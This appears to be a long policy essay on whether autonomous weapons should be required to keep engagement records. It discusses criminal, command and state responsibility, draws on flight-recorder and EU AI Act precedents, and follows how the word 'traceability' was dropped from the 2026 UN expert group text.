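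The British and American statements present records as an advantage of autonomous weapons, whereas Portugal makes traceability a condition for using force at all. A government can praise the records its weapons produce without accepting that it must make, keep or disclose them.

In a 2013 paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a "glass box" for autonomous weapons, so that investigators could see what a system did and on what basis. Boulanin and Bo go further, suggesting that states prohibit technical features that make it impossible to trace the cause of an incident, which could include machine-learning algorithms that nobody can explain. Taken literally, this would rule out much modern target-recognition software. A recording duty would be less restrictive, because armed forces could use such software provided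 they kept the images and software versions that investigators need to test it.

### Three kinds of responsibility

What investigators could prove from a record depends on who might be responsible and under which rules.

Individual criminal liability is the hardest to establish. Prosecutors must prove a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, such as the intent to attack civilians or the knowledge that an attack would cause excessive civilian harm. Bo and colleagues report that experts disagree about how autonomy affects proving a state of mind. Some expect complex code to obscure the link between a person's intention and the harm. Others think the link will become clearer, because users record their intentions when they program the weapon to attack a certain target under certain conditions. The second view is plausible if the instructions are specific. In the invented strike in the previous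 section, the captain ordered an attack on rocket launchers only, so the log would be good evidence that the captain did not intend to hit a lorry carrying pipes.

Many cases would involve carelessness rather than intent. A log might prove that an officer launched a weapon knowing it made frequent mistakes, but lawyers disagree about whether such recklessness is enough for a war crime. Failing to take precautions in attack is not in itself a war crime. Boulanin and Bo ask whether an operator who fails to suspend an attack that is expected to harm civilians would count as deliberately attacking them. Investigators could use the log to prove that the operator had a clear picture and 20 seconds to act, but a court would still have to decide whether doing nothing was a crime.

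Developers are even harder to prosecute. The most suitable charge is usually aiding and abetting. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the ICC, this requires a person to have acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. An engineer who trained a target library years before a war would rarely meet that standard, and it is unclear whether the law of war crimes covers work that ended before the fighting began. The library's version number in the engagement record might help investigators find the right team among many contractors, but it would not be evidence of the team's purpose.

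Command responsibility has a lower threshold. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders are criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Records are particularly useful here because logs of earlier mistakes can prove that a commander had been warned. Some scholars also argue that commanders could be negligent if they did not install a software update that they knew would make a weapon more accurate. A record of the software version would show whether the update had been installed.

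However, command responsibility concerns crimes by subordinates, and a weapon cannot commit a crime. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), writes both that the doctrine fails for autonomous weapons and that it is a key mechanism for holding commanders liable for deploying defective ones. These claims are hard to reconcile unless courts extend the doctrine to treat a weapon somewhat like a subordinate. Scholars who favour this extension would require the commander to monitor the weapon constantly and be able to abort its attack. A commander could not meet that requirement once a munition lost its radio link, however good its recorder was.

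To hold a state responsible, investigators must establish that someone whose conduct is attributable to the state broke one of its obligations, but they do not need to find a guilty individual. Mako thinks a weapon's unpredictable behaviour makes attribution difficult. This seems overstated for armed forces, because the first Additional Protocol makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its forces, and launching a weapon is such an act. The harder question is whether an unintended strike breaches IHL. Boulanin and Bo note a debate about whether a violation of the principle of distinction must be deliberate. Records of testing, orders and earlier errors would help show whether the state took the precautions it should have.

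The table below shows how these rules apply to four versions of the invented strike. In each version, the weapon destroyed a civilian lorry, and investigators have the engagement record and the files it refers to.

| What the records establish | Captain's criminal liability | Superior's command responsibility | State responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The captain's order listed cargo lorries, although staff had reported that only civilians drove them in the area | Strong evidence of intent | Possible, if a superior knew or should have known and did nothing | Clear breach |
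| The captain had read a test report that lorries with long loads often scored as launchers | Depends on whether recklessness is enough | Depends on whether the captain committed a crime | Probable failure to take precautions |
| Headquarters had three logs of the same mistake but did not tell the captain | Unlikely | Good evidence of knowledge, but perhaps no crime by a subordinate | Strong evidence of a failure to take precautions |
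| No test or earlier log had revealed the error | None | None | Disputed, and perhaps no breach |

Mako argues that mandatory logging would let courts evaluate whether harm was foreseeable. The table suggests that courts would need more than the log of the strike, because the first 31 minutes of that log could be identical in the last three cases, which differ in what people had learned beforehand. Better records could also help a court establish that nobody acted with the required intent, knowledge or negligence, but in that case they would not give it anyone to convict.

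### Faults, blame and legal reviews

Supporters also expect records to be useful outside trials. For example, engineers could use them to find faults and fix them in every weapon that runs the same software. Unlike a soldier's mistake, which usually affects one unit, a faulty target library is copied to the whole fleet.

Pooling records would make rare faults much easier to notice. Suppose the software mistakes a loaded lorry for a launcher in one engagement out of 200, with each error independent of the others. A unit that carries out 50 engagements has about a 78% chance of never encountering the mistake (0.995^50), whereas a pool of 5,000 records would contain about 25 examples. Engineers could recognise them only if someone had established what the weapon hit, so an entry such as "destroyed, type unconfirmed" would help little.

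Bo and colleagues expect administrative and safety investigations to become more important, because violations involving autonomous weapons may result from many small failures across an organisation. Criminal investigators look for an individual who committed a serious offence. Administrative investigators can look into lesser breaches and faulty procedures, while safety investigators examine how the equipment performed. Both administrative and safety investigators could use records from strikes that harmed nobody, including near misses.

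Records could also protect people from unfair blame. An operator who failed to abort an attack may look negligent until investigators see that the picture reached the screen only three seconds before the dive, or that the operator sent an abort command and the munition never received it. Investigators would then turn to the radio link, or to whoever approved the weapon for use with so little time to intervene.

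States party to the first Additional Protocol must review the legality of new weapons, and they usually do so from tests. Engagement records would let reviewers check whether a weapon performs as well in a city at war as it did on a test range, and reconsider their approval if it does not. The United States has mentioned a more practical use, automatically generating information about unexploded ordnance. Supporters also hope for deterrence, assuming that people take more care when others may read the record.

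### Flight recorders and car recorders

The best-known precedent is the aircraft flight recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) dates its introduction to 1958, for larger aircraft. The first recorders stored navigation data, the positions of the control surfaces and the pilots' movements of the controls. Modern ones record more than 1,000 parameters, including the headings, speeds and altitudes that pilots select on the autopilot. These settings are the nearest equivalent to the limits a commander sets for an autonomous weapon, because investigators can use them to compare what the crew asked for with what the aircraft did.

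Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, states that the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame. Supporters of mandatory records for autonomous weapons want to prevent mistakes and identify wrongdoers. These aims can conflict, because people have less reason to cooperate with recording, or to speak frankly about what was recorded, if doing so could lead to a prosecution.

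Event data recorders in cars are a more limited precedent. They mainly record a short period around a crash, so they contain little about the decisions that led up to it. The American federal rule does not require manufacturers to install a recorder, but it specifies what one must capture if they do. The European Union has required recorders in all new cars since July 2024. It also requires the data to be anonymous and lets national authorities use them only for accident research and analysis. American courts, however, admit recorder data as evidence, so the same device can serve different purposes under different laws.

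### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka extended the idea to robots in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), which proposed the kind of recorder mentioned in the previous section. They argued that without such a recorder, investigators would struggle to find out how and why a robot caused an accident. Winfield told The Guardian, as quoted in Futurism's *Experts Want Robots to Have an "Ethical Black Box"*, that without an internal log it would be "more or less impossible to tell what happened".

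*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) makes the stronger claim that investigators could discover exactly why a robot made a wrong decision if its recorder stored the internal states of its "ethical governor", a component that checks planned actions against ethical rules. This is believable for a component that follows explicit rules, but not for a neural network that recognises targets, which has no such rules to read. The paper also calls for agreed protocols for investigating accidents, and for more research into which data to record, how often and over what period.

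Winfield and colleagues turned the proposal into a draft open standard for social robots, robots designed to interact with people. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. The recorder must also store the name and contact details of a person responsible for the robot, a simple measure that would be useful for weapons too.

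The draft requires very little beyond this. Operational records must include bookkeeping fields such as the time and a checksum, but sensor readings, camera images, motor commands and the robot's decisions with their reasons are optional. A manufacturer could therefore comply with a nearly empty log. The checksum uses a non-cryptographic function, which can reveal accidental damage but offers little protection against deliberate edits. Winfield and colleagues published this first draft for comment, and its choices may suit a toy or a care robot. A military standard would need to make the important fields compulsory and protect them from alteration by the people who hold the log.

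### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a more recent and more general recording rule. *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events ..." throughout their lifetime. These include some systems used in employment, credit assessment, law enforcement and medical devices. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and oversee its operation. Article 19, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's online guide to the Act, requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

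For most systems, Article 12 describes what logs are for but does not specify their contents. It is more specific about remote biometric identification systems, such as software that looks for wanted people in camera footage. Logs for these systems must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

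This list is the closest the civilian rules come to targeting. In the invented strike, it would preserve the time, the target library, the image of the lorry and the name of anyone who verified the target. It would not require a record of the vehicle the weapon rejected at minute 12, because that search produced no match. It also omits the captain's order and the firing threshold. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* similarly argues that the current practice of logging inputs, outputs and errors is insufficient where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or ineffective oversight.

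None of this applies to purely military systems. According to the legal forum Verfassungsblog, negotiators agreed on this exclusion in the final stages of their talks. It covers AI systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public body or a private company operates them. A firm that sells the same recognition software to the police may still have to provide logs for that use. The preamble, quoted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, describes public international law as the more appropriate framework for military AI. But that framework has no explicit recording duty for autonomous weapons, so the exclusion leaves any such duty to negotiations such as those under the CCW.

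The civilian duty has not started either. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed many obligations for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing safety legislation. Legislators blamed delays in producing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Article 12 is evidence that lawmakers consider automatic logs reasonable for risky software, but nobody yet knows how well the logs will work.

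### Recorders without independent investigators

A critic can accept what supporters say about aircraft and still doubt that the comparison helps the case for requiring records. McKendrick (2022), in *Time for Black-Box Recorders in Vehicles and Robots?*, credits flight recorders for the success of American crash investigators. But those recorders supply evidence to the investigators' agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, which wants to find the fault and has the authority to look for it. The board is independent of the airlines and aircraft manufacturers, and it publishes its findings so that others can act on them.

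Most armed forces have nothing comparable for strikes. They usually investigate themselves, decide what evidence to gather and how to assess it, and have no general obligation to publish details. Bo and colleagues note that outside investigators depend on a state's willingness to share information, unless they act under a binding UN Security Council decision. Internal and external investigators have often reached different conclusions about the same incident.

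Bo and colleagues cite observers who attribute the weakness of internal investigations to missing recordings, a preference for military over civilian sources, a lack of standard procedures, and a habit of treating each incident in isolation. An event recorder would provide the missing recordings, and pooled records might reveal patterns across incidents. But the recorder could worsen the preference for military sources, because its log is also a military source and an officer may trust a score of 0.93 over a resident who says the lorry was carrying pipes. People seeking compensation may also be unable to obtain evidence because the system's design and training data are classified, as Mako points out, and armed forces could easily classify the engagement records too.

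Supporters reasonably reply that independent investigators need records too. A state can open its archives or create an independent board years after a strike, but nobody can recover sensor data that a munition never transmitted. This is a reason to require records even before independent investigative bodies exist, provided the rule also specifies how long states must keep them. A six-month minimum like the AI Act's would be far too short for a war crimes investigation.

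The reply does not make a recorder sufficient, and some supporters have also proposed institutions to go with it. Bo and colleagues urge states to consider whether outside investigators should have the same access to logs as internal ones. Mako wants an international body to monitor compliance. McKendrick describes a proposal by Gregory Falco and colleagues for civilian robots and vehicles, which combines audit trails with independent audits. Such arrangements would make a recording duty resemble the aviation system that supporters cite. If states adopted only the recording duty, armed forces could still use the records to repair their weapons and discipline their own personnel, but outsiders would have to rely on the armed forces' account of what the records contained.

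## Why some states resist a duty to record, and what the 2026 UN text says

Several governments resist any international rule that would require their armed forces to make and keep engagement records. The dispute peaked in Geneva between 31 August and 4 September 2026, when the GGE held its last session before the CCW's review conference. No draft contained a detailed recording duty, so delegates argued about the word "traceable" and a paragraph on internal investigations, either of which supporters of records could have used as a basis for such a duty.

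Most of what delegates said there is recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a series of automatic transcripts of each meeting. The transcripts are useful but rough. The software often drops the letters of sub-paragraphs, and in the transcript for the afternoon of 3 September, Stop Killer Robots appears as "Slovakia, Robert". Paragraph numbers also changed between drafts. The passage on traceability was 39(c) in July, 40(c) in August and 39(c) again in September, so it is safer to call it the traceability clause and the other passage the investigation paragraph.

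### How traceability entered the draft

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS required states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve IHL violations, and for acting on the findings. It did not mention logs, records or traceability. Its other accountability measures were understandable interfaces, instructions and training, which help people before or during an attack. Under this text, a state could have set up an investigation office without keeping the records its investigators would need.

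Traceability had appeared in earlier drafts and returned in 2026. In den Bosch circulated a revised text on 5 June and copied it into the draft final report of 7 July, according to the United Nations transcript of the opening meeting. The ICRC said the clause in the July draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapons operate. It considered the clause essential because, together with a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, it put the IHL rule against indiscriminate attacks into practice.

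On 11 August, In den Bosch suggested removing the word "adequately" and extending the clause to cover a weapon's effects as well as its operation. Under the revised clause, states should ensure that the weapons identify, select and engage targets in a predictable and reliable manner, and that their functioning and effects are "predictable, explainable and traceable". Norway's delegate pointed out that the word "should" made the clause expressly non-binding. Even if everyone had accepted it, no state would have had to install an event recorder.

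Governments fought over the text anyway because it was meant to be used in drafting a later instrument. Ireland's delegate wanted the concepts included so that "our successors can carry them forward", and opponents had the same reason to keep them out.

### Whether existing law is enough

The broadest objection is that IHL already covers the matter. Armed forces that fire artillery must distinguish civilians from military targets, weigh civilian harm, take precautions and deal with war crimes, but no treaty specifies what data the gun must log. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that Russia took this view at a September preparatory meeting. Russia's delegate saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions, said autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and wanted to leave the forms and methods of human control to each state.

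The US delegate said that IHL contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon. The delegate argued that commanders need to understand it well enough to follow the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, so any measure in the text should refer to those rules. The delegate proposed a version that kept testing for reliability and dropped the other terms. The delegate also objected that the investigation paragraph presented "a good implementation practice as an obligation", and proposed replacing "must" with "should". India accepted the principle but agreed that the paragraph turned a best practice into a duty.

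These objections have some force. If a treaty required a log of every engagement, a state that lost a log would break the treaty even if the attack had been lawful. Supporters may want that, but it would be a new duty. Delegates had heard repeatedly that the text would create no new obligations, and Türkiye wanted a clause confirming this.

Pakistan gave the fullest reply. Its delegate argued that customary law already requires states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations, and that nobody can investigate effectively or establish individual accountability after an attack unless the weapon is traceable. Pakistan called the four concepts the "load-bearing connection" between the parts of the text on human control and those on accountability. Ukraine's delegate also considered the duty to investigate part of customary law, and added that it does not fall solely within a state's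 internal jurisdiction. Ireland described IHL as "a floor, not a ceiling" and noted that the CCW's protocol on mines already contains engineering requirements that general IHL lacks.

Predictability and reliability easily pass the American test, which ties each measure to the rules on attack, because commanders cannot judge proportionality unless they can predict what the weapon will do. Traceability fits the test less well because it matters mostly after the attack, when the decisions those rules govern have already been made. India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates drew a similar distinction. They were willing to work with predictability and reliability but had reservations about traceability and explainability. China wanted to keep only "reliable".

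But traceability can help commanders take precautions. Commanders who know from earlier logs that a weapon confuses loaded lorries with rocket launchers can keep it away from roads that such lorries use. Drafters could therefore write the link to IHL that the United States asked for, although that link would more easily justify keeping records for learning than for prosecutors.

Türkiye's delegate said that if a weapon identifies and engages a target without human intervention, the law has not settled which individual is responsible and "on what factual basis". An unconditional duty to ensure individual accountability would prejudge that question. In den Bosch answered that the text contained terms such as traceability for exactly this reason. That addresses only part of Türkiye's objection, because records can supply the facts, but states or courts would still have to decide who is responsible.

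### What "traceable" means

Russia's delegate said his government still did not understand what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how anyone would apply them. He offered to help define them, but would not accept a text that merely mentioned them. India's delegate said that traceability and explainability were not IHL terms and had no common interpretation, and that "operationally, we do not really know what they would entail" for weapon design. Israel and the United Arab Emirates made similar points.

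This is a fair objection to the clause as drafted. An engineer who had to make a munition "traceable" would not know whether to archive the training data, store the camera images or stamp a serial number on the casing. Delegates used "traceable" and closely related words in at least four ways. The last column of the table gives the records each use implies.

| Speaker | What the term covers | What a state would need to keep |
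|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The life cycle, data and decision logic behind an AI system's outputs | Development files, and perhaps some data from use |
| Nottingham University | A weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour | Sensor data and classifications from each engagement |
| Pakistan | What investigators need to hold individuals accountable afterwards | The same data, plus orders, limits and approvals |
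| India | The whereabouts of each weapon throughout its life | Inventory and transfer records |

India's delegate had reservations about the word "traceable", but in a separate proposal he wanted states to ensure "proper tracing and record keeping" so that autonomous weapons do not reach terrorists. India therefore did not object to record-keeping in general. An inventory of weapons would not show why a munition struck a lorry, but it could reveal that an engagement record was missing.

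In the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 2 September, Britain's delegate said that none of the terms has a distinct legal meaning, but that they are widely used technical terms that appear in national and multilateral statements. In those statements, "traceable" generally refers to the ability to reconstruct how an AI system came to its outputs, which is close to explainability, rather than to tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. Britain did not object to keeping the word if the text tied it to explainability, but thought "explainable" alone would be clearer.

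Dropping "traceable" would have let armed forces use a system in war without storing anything, as long as engineers had shown on a test range that they could explain its outputs. The British delegate did not mention this drawback. Britain itself had said in 2018 that an autonomous system would need automated recording to operate legally. For target-recognition software based on neural networks, stored images and software versions are better evidence than explanations.

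Several governments wanted to soften the clause instead. France's delegate said that complete explainability may not always be possible or necessary for weapons that use machine learning, and proposed adding "adequately" before "predictable, explainable and traceable". Australia, Singapore and Japan supported a qualifier of this kind. Türkiye asked for a qualifier on predictability, arguing that nobody can guarantee how a learning system will behave. South Korea suggested moving the concepts to a separate paragraph that only encouraged states to pursue them. These changes would have lowered the standard without specifying what states had to trace.

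A definition of traceability would have helped more. On 3 September, Nottingham University's speaker said the term refers to "recording, retaining, and reconstructing inputs, outputs, and behaviors", which is close to a recording duty. An engineer could work from this definition, and it would resolve most of the Russian complaint about the term's meaning. But it came the day before the deadline, from an observer with no say in the consensus. It also leaves out the people involved, since a commander's order is not obviously an input to the weapon.

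Norway questioned whether a definition was needed at this stage, since the text was only a starting point and nobody ever settles every interpretation of a concept. That argument is reasonable for a list of topics to discuss later, but less persuasive to a government that expects a vague term to become an obligation.

On 2 September, at least fourteen states spoke in favour of keeping the term "traceability". Mexico's delegate said that predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability make meaningful human control and accountability possible. Spain's delegate called them cornerstones of compliance with IHL, and Peru's considered them key to it. Brazil's delegate said that predictability and reliability help people anticipate and limit a weapon's effects, while explainability and traceability make accountability possible. Russia, the United States, China, India, Israel and the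 United Arab Emirates objected to the term "traceability" or had reservations about it.

### Secrecy and cost

A defence ministry might also worry that an enemy could capture the records, or that cheap munitions cannot carry a recorder. No delegation raised either concern on 2 September, but both deserve an answer.

The details investigators use to learn why a weapon fired would also help an enemy fool it. If the munition in the invented strike had failed to explode and the enemy had recovered a readable log, they would have learned that the weapon attacks only after five images score at least 0.90, that it scored one vehicle at 0.58 and moved on, and that the operator has 20 seconds to abort. Their engineers could then build decoys that score above 0.90, or copy whatever gave the rejected vehicle its low score. With a hundred such logs, they could work out where and when a unit usually looks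 for targets.

Encryption removes much of this risk. A recorder can encrypt each entry with a public key while the private key needed to decrypt it stays at headquarters, so an enemy who captures the memory cannot read it. The enemy may still be able to test the captured munition's software directly, but that would be true without a recorder.

Disclosure is a separate problem. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that nothing in the report requires states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. A recording duty is compatible with this condition because the record has to name the software version but not contain the code. A state's own investigators can run that version on a military computer, and outsiders can hold a digital fingerprint of the log without reading it.

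Secrecy therefore justifies limiting who may read a record, but it is a weak reason for not making one. A government may also resist recording because records can leak, or because a court or a later government may demand them. This motive is harder to defend publicly, since it amounts to an argument against accountability.

The objection about cheap munitions applies only to data from the weapon in flight, because the order, the settings and the operator's inputs exist on the ground. Ukraine, which uses cheap drones in very large numbers, did not raise this objection. Its delegate said the traceability clause reflected "ordinary common sense", although he specifically defended only predictability and reliability.

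### Whether national procedures already cover the need

Russia wanted to delete the investigation paragraph. Its delegate called the paragraph an attempt to interfere in states' internal affairs and compared its wording to a "dictate". China also appealed to sovereignty and differences in national circumstances. Türkiye thought that requiring "effective internal mechanisms" began to prescribe what institutions a state must have, and offered "appropriate" as a compromise.

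Pakistan's delegate replied that the operative word was "internal". The paragraph named no forum, procedure or institution, so each state could design its own. In den Bosch had already adjusted the paragraph to make clear that states would investigate only their own use of the weapons. This seems close to the least intrusive text that could still require investigations.

A better argument for leaving the matter to states is that some already have rules on traceability. The US Department of Defense made "traceable" one of its five ethical principles for AI in 2020, and the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, applies those principles to weapons that use AI. The traceability principle calls for staff who understand the technology, and for auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. NATO's 2021 AI strategy combines explainability and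 traceability in one principle, which relies on reviews, validation and similar procedures. The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding 2023 text, calls for documentation that defence personnel can audit. Britain's JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive, concentrates on governance and assurance for military AI.

These policies weaken the claim that "traceable" is unintelligible, at least when the United States makes it. An American official could reply that a ministry can interpret and revise its own policy, whereas other governments and courts would interpret a treaty. That is a good reason to define the word before putting it in a treaty, but not a good reason to leave it out.

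The policies are weaker evidence that a recording duty is unnecessary, because their traceability principles mainly concern how people build and check a system. Documenting how a system was developed is a different task from recording its engagements, as the invented strike illustrates.

| Question about the strike | Development documentation | Engagement record |
|---|---|---|
| Which pictures trained target library 17? | Yes | No, only the library's number |
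| Had anyone tested it on lorries with long loads? | Yes | No |
| What did the camera show at 30:12? | No | Yes |
| What limits did the captain set? | No | Yes |
| Did the operator have time to abort? | Only the intended time | Yes |

An armed force could satisfy a principle of this kind by keeping only detailed records of its software and training data, or only a log of every strike, but investigators need both.

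Some armed forces record engagements under their own procedures, as Ukraine's strike reports show. But a government can change its procedures or suspend them during a war, and outsiders may never find out. National rules therefore partly meet the need for documentation, but they do not guarantee a record of any particular attack.

### The proposal to keep operational logs

A speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security accepted that the four terms were uncertain, and suggested writing their substance into the relevant provisions instead of listing the terms in one clause. The text already did much of this. The ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate implied predictability, the measures on testing and bias implied reliability, and the requirement that people be able to understand the weapons implied explainability.

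The speaker called traceability "perhaps the concept least represented" and thought it would be most useful in the investigation paragraph. Under the proposed addition, states "should" keep operational logs or similar records, detailed enough for them to reconstruct and review the "functioning" of their weapons. The addition would keep the substance of the traceability clause in the text even if that clause were not adopted.

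The sentence avoids several of the objections. It omits the disputed adjective and names something engineers know how to make. Each state would keep its own logs and would not have to show them to anyone. The sentence is also only a recommendation because it uses "should", the verb the United States, Türkiye and China wanted in the investigation paragraph.

The sentence also has gaps. "Functioning" describes the machine, so a state might keep the munition's sensor readings but discard the captain's order and the operator's inputs. Those ground records are the easiest to preserve and the most informative about human responsibility. Adding "and use" after "functioning" would help. The sentence also sets no retention period and lets each state judge what is sufficient, so a force that deleted its logs after a month could claim to have complied.

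The proposal came near the end of the debate. Only Panama, Japan and one observer organisation spoke afterwards, and none of them mentioned it. In den Bosch thanked the speaker for showing where the concepts appeared elsewhere in the text.

### How the word disappeared

In den Bosch presented a revised draft the next morning. According to the United Nations transcript, he acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms as agreed IHL language, but said the clause was very important to many others. He kept "predictable" and "traceable" and removed "explainable", the opposite of what Britain had suggested. He also cut the investigation paragraph to its essentials, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters".

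This did not satisfy the objectors. That afternoon the American delegate said he would prefer to delete the traceability clause, but was willing to work on its concepts if others accepted that this would take much more effort. Israel supported deletion and objected in particular to the word "traceable". Pakistan's delegate did not see how states could ensure accountability without traceability, but was open to qualifiers. Ireland, Panama, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium and Peru also defended the clause. In den Bosch set the clause aside for further work, with about a day left.

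The group decides by consensus, so the number of defenders made little difference. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, reports that the final text, adopted in the early hours of 5 September, no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The organization names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the draft. UNODA (2026) lists the adopted report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

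In den Bosch's summary for the preparatory meeting fits this account. He described measures to reduce risk, based on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects, and measures on responsibility and accountability. He did not mention traceability or records. Human Rights Watch does not list the investigation paragraph among the deletions, so some version of it probably survived. However, neither account suggests that states added a duty to keep logs.

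Leaving out traceability had little immediate effect, because a non-binding clause with an undefined term would not have put a recorder on any weapon. The omission matters more for later negotiations. Supporters will have to reintroduce traceability as an addition, and opponents can answer that the group already considered it and left it out. Ireland had said before the adoption that it regarded the elements as non-exhaustive, so that states could bring back missing concepts later. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

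### The November conference

The GGE recommended that the review conference endorse its elements "without prejudging" the nature of a future instrument, and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported negotiations on binding rules, including 70 CCW parties, a majority of the convention's members. Türkiye joined the consensus but maintained that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

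States disagreed about the next step. According to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting, Austria asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol and said that another round of deliberation would not resolve the outstanding issues. Russia wanted a new mandate for the GGE but thought the group should remain a forum for discussion. JURIST reported that the November conference did not adopt a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed one. The legal status of any future instrument is therefore undecided.

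This uncertainty affects what supporters of records can ask for. States that rejected "must" in September might accept a recommendation to keep logs in a political document, but nobody could enforce the recommendation. In a treaty, the same states would have more reason to fight over definitions, retention periods and access. The Utrecht sentence could serve as a first draft for either document, since negotiators could change its "should" to "must" for a treaty.

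## The objection that records legitimise weapons without human control

The legitimation objection is that a recording duty would require too little of armed forces and could legitimise weapons without human control. The governments that resisted traceability in Geneva had the opposite concern, that it would place too many demands on armed forces.

The objection combines three claims. The first is that recording an attack does not give anyone control over it. The second is that a rule about how to record a weapon's engagements presupposes that armed forces may use the weapon. The third is a prediction that governments and voters will feel less need to ban or restrict a weapon once it has a safeguard they can see.

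Together these claims make a serious case. Many opponents of autonomous weapons object to software choosing whom to kill. A recorder leaves that choice with the software but helps a defence minister reassure parliament. Better recorders make the reassurance more convincing, so an excellent recorder could do more political harm than a poor one that nobody trusts.

### Who makes the objection

No prominent organisation appears to have made this argument against recording itself. Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch, the two campaign groups most likely to make it, both want traceability in the UN text.

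Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the GGE's September session, lists traceability and measures to promote accountability among the elements that states should preserve. It gives more space to the elements of human control: a responsible chain of command, limits on where, when and how often a weapon may attack, a guarantee that only a human can change its targets, and the ability to shut it down. The organisation also wanted the prohibitions to cover weapons that target people, but was willing to leave that to later negotiations.

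Stop Killer Robots made two statements on 4 March that may seem to conflict. It said in *Box V* (2026) that accountability requires meaningful human control, but in *Box IV* (2026) it asked states to restore the language on traceability.

The statements are consistent. The coalition treats traceability as necessary for understanding a weapon, understanding as necessary for control, and control as necessary for accountability. A weapon must therefore be traceable to pass the coalition's test, but traceability alone is not enough, and a good log does not show that someone was in control.

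The coalition's claim about accountability is too strong if taken literally. A court could hold an officer accountable for launching a weapon that nobody could control, because the officer decided to launch it. A state can also be responsible for a strike when no individual is guilty. The claim is more convincing if it concerns the choice of a particular target, since it is hard to see who could fairly be held accountable for a choice that nobody made or could have prevented.

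The complaint closest to this objection in the UN talks concerned a different clause. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, describes an online meeting in January at which participants criticised a paragraph that let states develop and acquire prohibited autonomous weapons for training and countermeasures. The chair had taken the paragraph from the treaty that bans cluster munitions. Some participants thought it implied that it was acceptable for states to keep weapons that IHL prohibits, which is a version of the permission claim. But one of them also complained that the chair had left out that treaty's reporting and transparency obligations, and so wanted more record-keeping, at least for any prohibited weapons that states kept.

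Some people who defend autonomous weapons also mention tracing. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024), a talk, argues that these weapons can be highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviour, and suggests that the UN promote better ways to monitor and trace military decisions. Critics worry about this pairing, though the talk does not offer tracing as the reason the weapons are acceptable.

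The legitimation objection to engagement records therefore mostly extends arguments scholars have made about other safeguards, especially human oversight. How well those arguments apply to records depends on which of the three claims is at issue.

### Two attacks with complete logs

The control claim can be tested on the hypothetical munition from the earlier sections, which gives its operator 20 seconds to abort. Suppose it destroys a real rocket launcher in each of two attacks on different days.

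In the first attack, the operator is supervising one munition. She enlarges the image, compares it with a picture an observation drone took a few minutes earlier, sees that the road is empty, and lets the attack go ahead. In the second, the operator is supervising ten. The image arrives while he is stopping another munition from hitting a bus, and he never looks at it.

| Log entry | Operator examines the target | Operator never sees the target |
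|---|---|---|
| Order, area and time limit | Complete | Complete |
| Launcher score | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Image reaches the ground station | 30:20 | 30:20 |
| Operator's inputs | Enlarges image; opens the drone's picture | None for this munition; aborts another's attack at 30:33 |
| Abort window closes | 30:40, no command | 30:40, no command |
| Hash check | Passes | Passes |

Both logs are complete and would satisfy a recording duty. But only the first operator exercised any judgement about the target, and the second attack would have gone the same way without an operator.

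One could argue that the captain controlled both attacks by choosing the area, the duration and the type of target, which is roughly how Türkiye interprets the UN text. But on that interpretation, the control in both cases came from the captain's order, and the recorder added none. The claim that recording adds no human control holds whichever account of human control one prefers.

The second operator's situation would not be unusual. Suppose each of his ten munitions opens three 20-second abort windows an hour, one per vehicle, at random times. Although the 30 windows would take up no more than ten minutes of the hour, about 28% of them would overlap with at least one other (1 − e^(−40/120)). A new window would open every 120 seconds on average, and two windows overlap if they open within 20 seconds of each other.

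Requiring operators to click an approval button would not solve the problem. A hurried operator could click two seconds after the image appeared, and the log would contain a name, a time and an explicit approval. To an outsider, this would look more like human control than a log showing only that the operator had not objected, even though the operator had barely glanced at the target.

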